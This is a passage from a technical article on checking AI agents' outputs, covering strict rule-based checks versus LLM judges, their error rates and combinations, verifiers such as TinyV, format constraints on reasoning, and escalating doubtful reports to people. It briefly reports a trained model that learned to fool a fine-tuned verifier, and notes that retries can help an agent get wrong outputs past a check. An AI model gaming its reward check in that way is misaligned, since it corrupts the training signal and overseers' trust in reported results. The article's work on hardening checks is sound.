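The correlation of 0.53 may be too high for this purpose. Xin calculated the errors from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without human labels, and warns that shared problem difficulty may account for part of the correlation. The correlation also varied with the form of the answer.

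| Form of the answer | Error correlation within a group | Correct answers rejected three times, starting from 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Number with a unit | 0.00 | 0.3% |
| Answer followed by extra whitespace | 0.09 | 1.5% |
| Fraction | 0.47 | 6.7% |
| Square root | 0.69 | 9.7% |

Retrying seems to help most with details that a model writes differently from one attempt to the next. It helps much less when the parser can't read the kind of expression the answer requires.

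Specific error messages help more than blind retries, as they did in the tests by Sankar and colleagues. But they also help an agent get a wrong output past the check, so developers should limit the number of attempts. If an agent made 14 independent attempts, all wrong, the semantic check in the example would have a 51% chance of accepting at least one, compared with 7% for the strict check.

### Combining the two checks

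A pipeline can send only the strict check's rejections to a judge, so that an output passes if either check accepts it. Or it can require both checks to accept. If the checks err independently, with false-rejection rates r₁ and r₂ and false-acceptance rates a₁ and a₂, the combined rates are

either accepts: false rejections r₁ × r₂, false acceptances a₁ + a₂ − a₁ × a₂

both must accept: false rejections r₁ + r₂ − r₁ × r₂, false acceptances a₁ × a₂

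| Arrangement | False rejections | False acceptances | Of 900 correct reports, rejects | Of 100 wrong reports, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check alone | 14% | 0.5% | 126 | 0.5 |
| Semantic check alone | 6% | 5% | 54 | 5 |
| Judge reviews strict rejections | 0.8% | 5.5% | 8 | 5.5 |
| Both must accept | 19.2% | 0.03% | 172 | 0.03 |

With these figures, letting the judge review rejections is best if a false acceptance is less than about 24 times as bad as a false rejection. The strict check alone is best if it is between 24 and 98 times as bad, and requiring both checks is best above that. The semantic check alone is never best. Reviewing only the rejections also saves money, because the judge reads 226 reports instead of 1,000.

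Two limits hold even though real checks do not err independently. If an output passes when either check accepts it, the pipeline passes at least as many wrong outputs as the judge alone would. If both must accept, the pipeline rejects at least as many correct outputs as the strict check alone would.

Huang and colleagues tested the first arrangement with Math-Verify's rules and a general 1.5-billion-parameter model, on answers to the four mathematics collections described earlier.

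| Check | Average precision | Average recall | Precision on Skywork-OR1 | Recall on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 92.9% | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Small model alone | 97.5% | 76.1% | 94.8% | 72.1% |
| Rules, then the small model | 98.0% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 90.3% |

Using a small model to recheck only the answers the rules rejected raised recall by about three points. Huang and colleagues describe the combination's precision as above 98%, which is true on average but not for Skywork-OR1, the most difficult collection. The model alone did worse than the rules, partly because it overthought simple cases. The combination still rejected 4.4% of correct answers, rather than the 1.7% expected if the two had erred independently, because the correct answers that the rules wrongly reject also tend to be hard for the model.

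In the training runs described earlier, models trained with this hybrid check scored 2.3 points higher than those trained with the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. The benefit can be larger where rules work badly. On general science questions, a model trained with a hybrid that used a different small verifier scored 45.0%, compared with 41.4% with the rules alone. But when the hybrid used the fine-tuned verifier that the model learned to fool, the model scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

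Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, fine-tuned a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to review rejections. Its 159,000 training examples, labeled by larger language models, were half correct answers and half wrong. The model answers only "True" or "False", because a version that reasoned first was too slow for training. Using the True/False model added 6% to the training time.

| Starting model and test | Rules only | Rules, then TinyV |
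|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math only | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of four tests | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math only | 62.7% | 69.1% |

Xu and colleagues chose the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math because their answers are hard for rules to check. This set accounts for about 95% of TinyV's average gain for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half of its gain for the other model. On the remaining tests, some results rose and others fell. TinyV therefore helped mainly with the hard-to-check answers it was built for.

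Part of TinyV's benefit probably comes early in training, when many problems have no accepted response and the model learns nothing from them. The rules found no correct response for about 50% of the problems, compared with only 35% for the larger models. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. They also mention xVerify, which is far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved a trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

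A team can decide whether to add a judge by labelling a sample of rejections, without knowing how often the agent is right overall. If a share q of the rejected outputs is correct, the judge's review is worthwhile as long as

(cost of a false acceptance) / (cost of a false rejection) < q × (1 − r) / ((1 − q) × a)

where r and a are the judge's error rates on those rejected outputs. In the audit of rejected responses mentioned earlier, which Xu and colleagues carried out, q was 38.5%. A judge with r = 6% and a = 5% would then be worth using if a false acceptance cost less than about 12 false rejections, before the cost of running the judge.

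A system can also choose a check by the type of output. Xin compared several checkers with human labels on 5,556 answers. A rule with a numeric tolerance was right on every answer that had a unit, while a 3-billion-parameter judge was right on 94.6% of those it graded. For other symbolic expressions, the judge was right on 96.0% and the rule on 94.9%. Sending each type to its best checker gave 97.1% accuracy but covered only 55.6% of the answers. Xin chose the best checkers on the same answers used to measure that accuracy, so the 97.1% is probably too high. The judge's scores also look worse in comparison because it graded mostly answers on which the rules disagreed.

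### Fixed formats and their effect on reasoning

Developers can avoid much interpretation by prescribing a format, as with the refund tool that takes only a whole number of cents. Researchers disagree about whether such a requirement makes the model's reasoning worse.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats could hurt reasoning but help with classification, where a fixed list of options prevents some errors. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed its results on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-output software.

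*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. It reports 144 comparisons on reasoning tasks with the six open models. Accuracy fell significantly in 72, rose significantly in 4 and showed no clear change in the rest. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average when they were only asked for a format. Most of the loss in the open models came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Using software to force every word to fit the format lowered it by another 1.6 points.

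Some of the apparent loss came from grading errors. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader failed to recognize correct answers embedded in unfamiliar markup, so the formats looked more harmful than they were. When Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick switched to an LLM judge for that set, the measured loss shrank.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has. Fan gave four models 100 hard mathematics problems and required a long JSON record with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. The last column comes from separate runs in which the model reasoned freely before writing the record.

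| Model | Free reasoning | JSON throughout | Reason first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test but none in *The Format Tax*. The difference probably comes from the length of Fan's record, because many of Haiku's responses hit the length limit before they were complete. The limit can't explain the whole effect, since GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a limit four times as high. Even the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

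Both research teams recommend reasoning first and formatting afterwards, which recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single response by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger, after which the software enforces the format. Converting the answer to the required format can introduce errors, as *Let Me Speak Freely?* found with a small Llama model. Forcing a tool call with no room for reasoning is much riskier, and in Fan's test it reduced GPT-4o-mini's score from 60% to 10%.

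A fixed report format can be worth using even if it makes an agent slightly less accurate, because it can reduce false rejections. If an agent is right 90% of the time and a strict check rejects 14% of its correct reports, 77.4% of all reports are both correct and accepted. A fixed format that cuts false rejections to 2% raises this share as long as the agent's accuracy stays above 79%. The format would therefore be worth using if it lowered accuracy by 4 points, but not if it lowered it by 28.

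### A third verdict

Some outputs remain doubtful under any rule, and a pipeline can send these to a person. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, and assume that the reviewer always decides correctly. The expected loss is (1 − q) × (loss from a false acceptance) if the pipeline accepts the output, q × (loss from a false rejection) if it rejects the output, and the loss from one review if it escalates. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

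Suppose a wrong report costs 200 dollars, rejecting a correct one costs 5, and a review costs 2. The pipeline should then accept a report if q, the probability that it is correct, is above 99%, reject it if q is below 40%, and escalate it otherwise. A pipeline can rarely measure q for a single report, but it can estimate q for groups of reports. The groups below assume the illustrative error rates, independent errors, and 900 correct reports out of 1,000.

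| Verdicts | Reports | Share correct | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check accepts | 774.5 | 99.9% | Accept |
| Strict check rejects, judge accepts | 123 | 96% | Escalate |
| Both reject | 102 | 7% | Reject |

Reviewing the middle group costs about 247 dollars, while accepting it would cost 995 and rejecting it 592. But only about five of the 123 reports are wrong, so here too reviewers may stop reading closely. A team can measure how often reviewers miss wrong reports by adding some that it knows to be wrong.

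*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* tests a system that can decline to answer. The system rewrites an answer as a series of steps and certifies it only if LLM judges accept every step. On difficult science questions, 56.3% of first answers were correct, compared with 87.6% of certified ones, but the system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts. On easier mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 96.7% to 98.5%, and the system declined 13% of attempts. A simple vote among eight answers, which used about as much generated text, was 82.9% accurate on the science questions when it answered the same share of attempts. The sample was too small to tell whether the step-by-step check was better than the vote.

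Certified answers were less reliable when they depended on an interpretation. The system can add an assumption, such as a choice of units, if a judge considers it standard. Of the answers certified without such an assumption, 96.3% were correct, compared with 78.4% of those that needed one. The two groups answered different questions, so the assumptions may not have caused the difference, but a pipeline could reasonably send answers that needed an assumption to a person.

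The system also sometimes declined to answer without a judge having found a problem. In a test run with a weaker configuration, 52 of 88 completed problems ended before any judge saw them, because the system had failed to write the answer as valid steps. A pipeline should therefore record why it escalates each output, since a person can resolve an ambiguous report, but an engineer has to fix a parser that crashes on every report with a euro sign.

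### Testing a check and keeping the evidence

A pipeline should keep the agent's original text beside the normalized version, for the same reason it should keep texts it has merged. The original also lets a team apply a corrected rule to old outputs. In the study of retries, Xin kept every trailing full stop and line break in the extracted answers because removing them would have hidden the cause of many rejections.

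Before using a check, a team can test it on pairs with known correct verdicts, as in Xin's audit of mathematics checkers. For the refund agent, the pairs might include these.

| Reference | Output | Correct verdict | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 dollars | $1,200.00 | Accept | Symbols and separators |
| 1200 dollars | 1200 USD, followed by a full stop | Accept | Units and punctuation |
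| 1200 dollars | €1,200 | Reject | Whether normalization removes the currency |
| 120,000 dollars | 120,001 dollars | Reject | Whether a relative tolerance grows too large |
| 1200 dollars | A refund of 1200 dollars was not issued | Reject | Negation |
| 1200 dollars | A single bracket | Reject | Whether a judge accepts meaningless text |

Testing a strict check on one pair for each rule and each boundary reveals more than testing it on thousands of similar pairs. A judge needs many more test pairs, because a correct verdict on one sentence guarantees little about its verdict on the next. Xin ran each comparison as a separate process with a five-second limit and recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.

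Such pairs show which forms fail but not how often an agent uses them, so the team also needs to label a random sample of real outputs. To support a false-acceptance rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, it must test about 600 wrong outputs and see none accepted. False rejections are easier to monitor. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small verifier during training and uses the results to estimate the false-rejection rate. In an experiment where rejections depended on the format, correcting the rewards with this estimate raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. The method does not cover accepted outputs, so a team has to sample those separately.

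Xin recommends that anyone who publishes a score also name the checker, its version, its extraction settings and the software it runs on. In the audit, Xin had to fix the version of one parsing component because the results differed between versions. Gupta and Joshi would add the following items for checks that developers use in training:

- both error rates, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training
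- the share of inputs that receive no valid verdict
- the results of deliberate attempts to fool any model-based check
- the score from a more trusted check, alongside the training reward
- the checker used for the final evaluation, if it is a different one

### Choosing a check

Huang and colleagues recommend rules when the rules have both high precision and high recall, and a hybrid check otherwise. For hybrids used in training, they prefer a discriminative verifier such as xVerify. The cost inequality extends this advice to other kinds of output.

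| Situation | Check likely to suit it |
|---|---|
| A wrong action is expensive, and the agent can correct its format and retry | Strict check with specific error messages |
| Answers are short and their type is known | Strict check with rules for that type |
| Correct answers vary in wording, and a false acceptance is fairly cheap | Strict check, with a judge for the rejections |
| The verdict depends on what a user meant | Judge, with doubtful cases sent to a person |
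| A mistake can't be undone, and delays are cheap | Both checks must accept, followed by a person if the stakes justify it |

The inequality can make a strict check look better than it is, because it uses an average false-rejection rate, which can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose 80% of customers write in English and 20% in French, and the check rejects 5% of correct English reports and 50% of correct French ones. The average is 14%, as in the earlier examples. Retries do little for the French-speaking customers if numbers are written the same way each time. A team should apply the inequality to each group separately and, if the check isn't worth using for a group, fix the rule or send that group's rejections to a judge.

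People may also switch off a check that interrupts them too often, and many Claude Code users write broad rules, perhaps partly for this reason. If people bypass a check for a share s of outputs, its real false-acceptance rate is s + (1 − s) × a. The strict check in the example has a = 0.5%, so its real rate exceeds the semantic check's 5% if people bypass it for more than about 4.5% of outputs. Beyond that point, the strict check rejects more correct outputs and lets more wrong ones through than the semantic check does.
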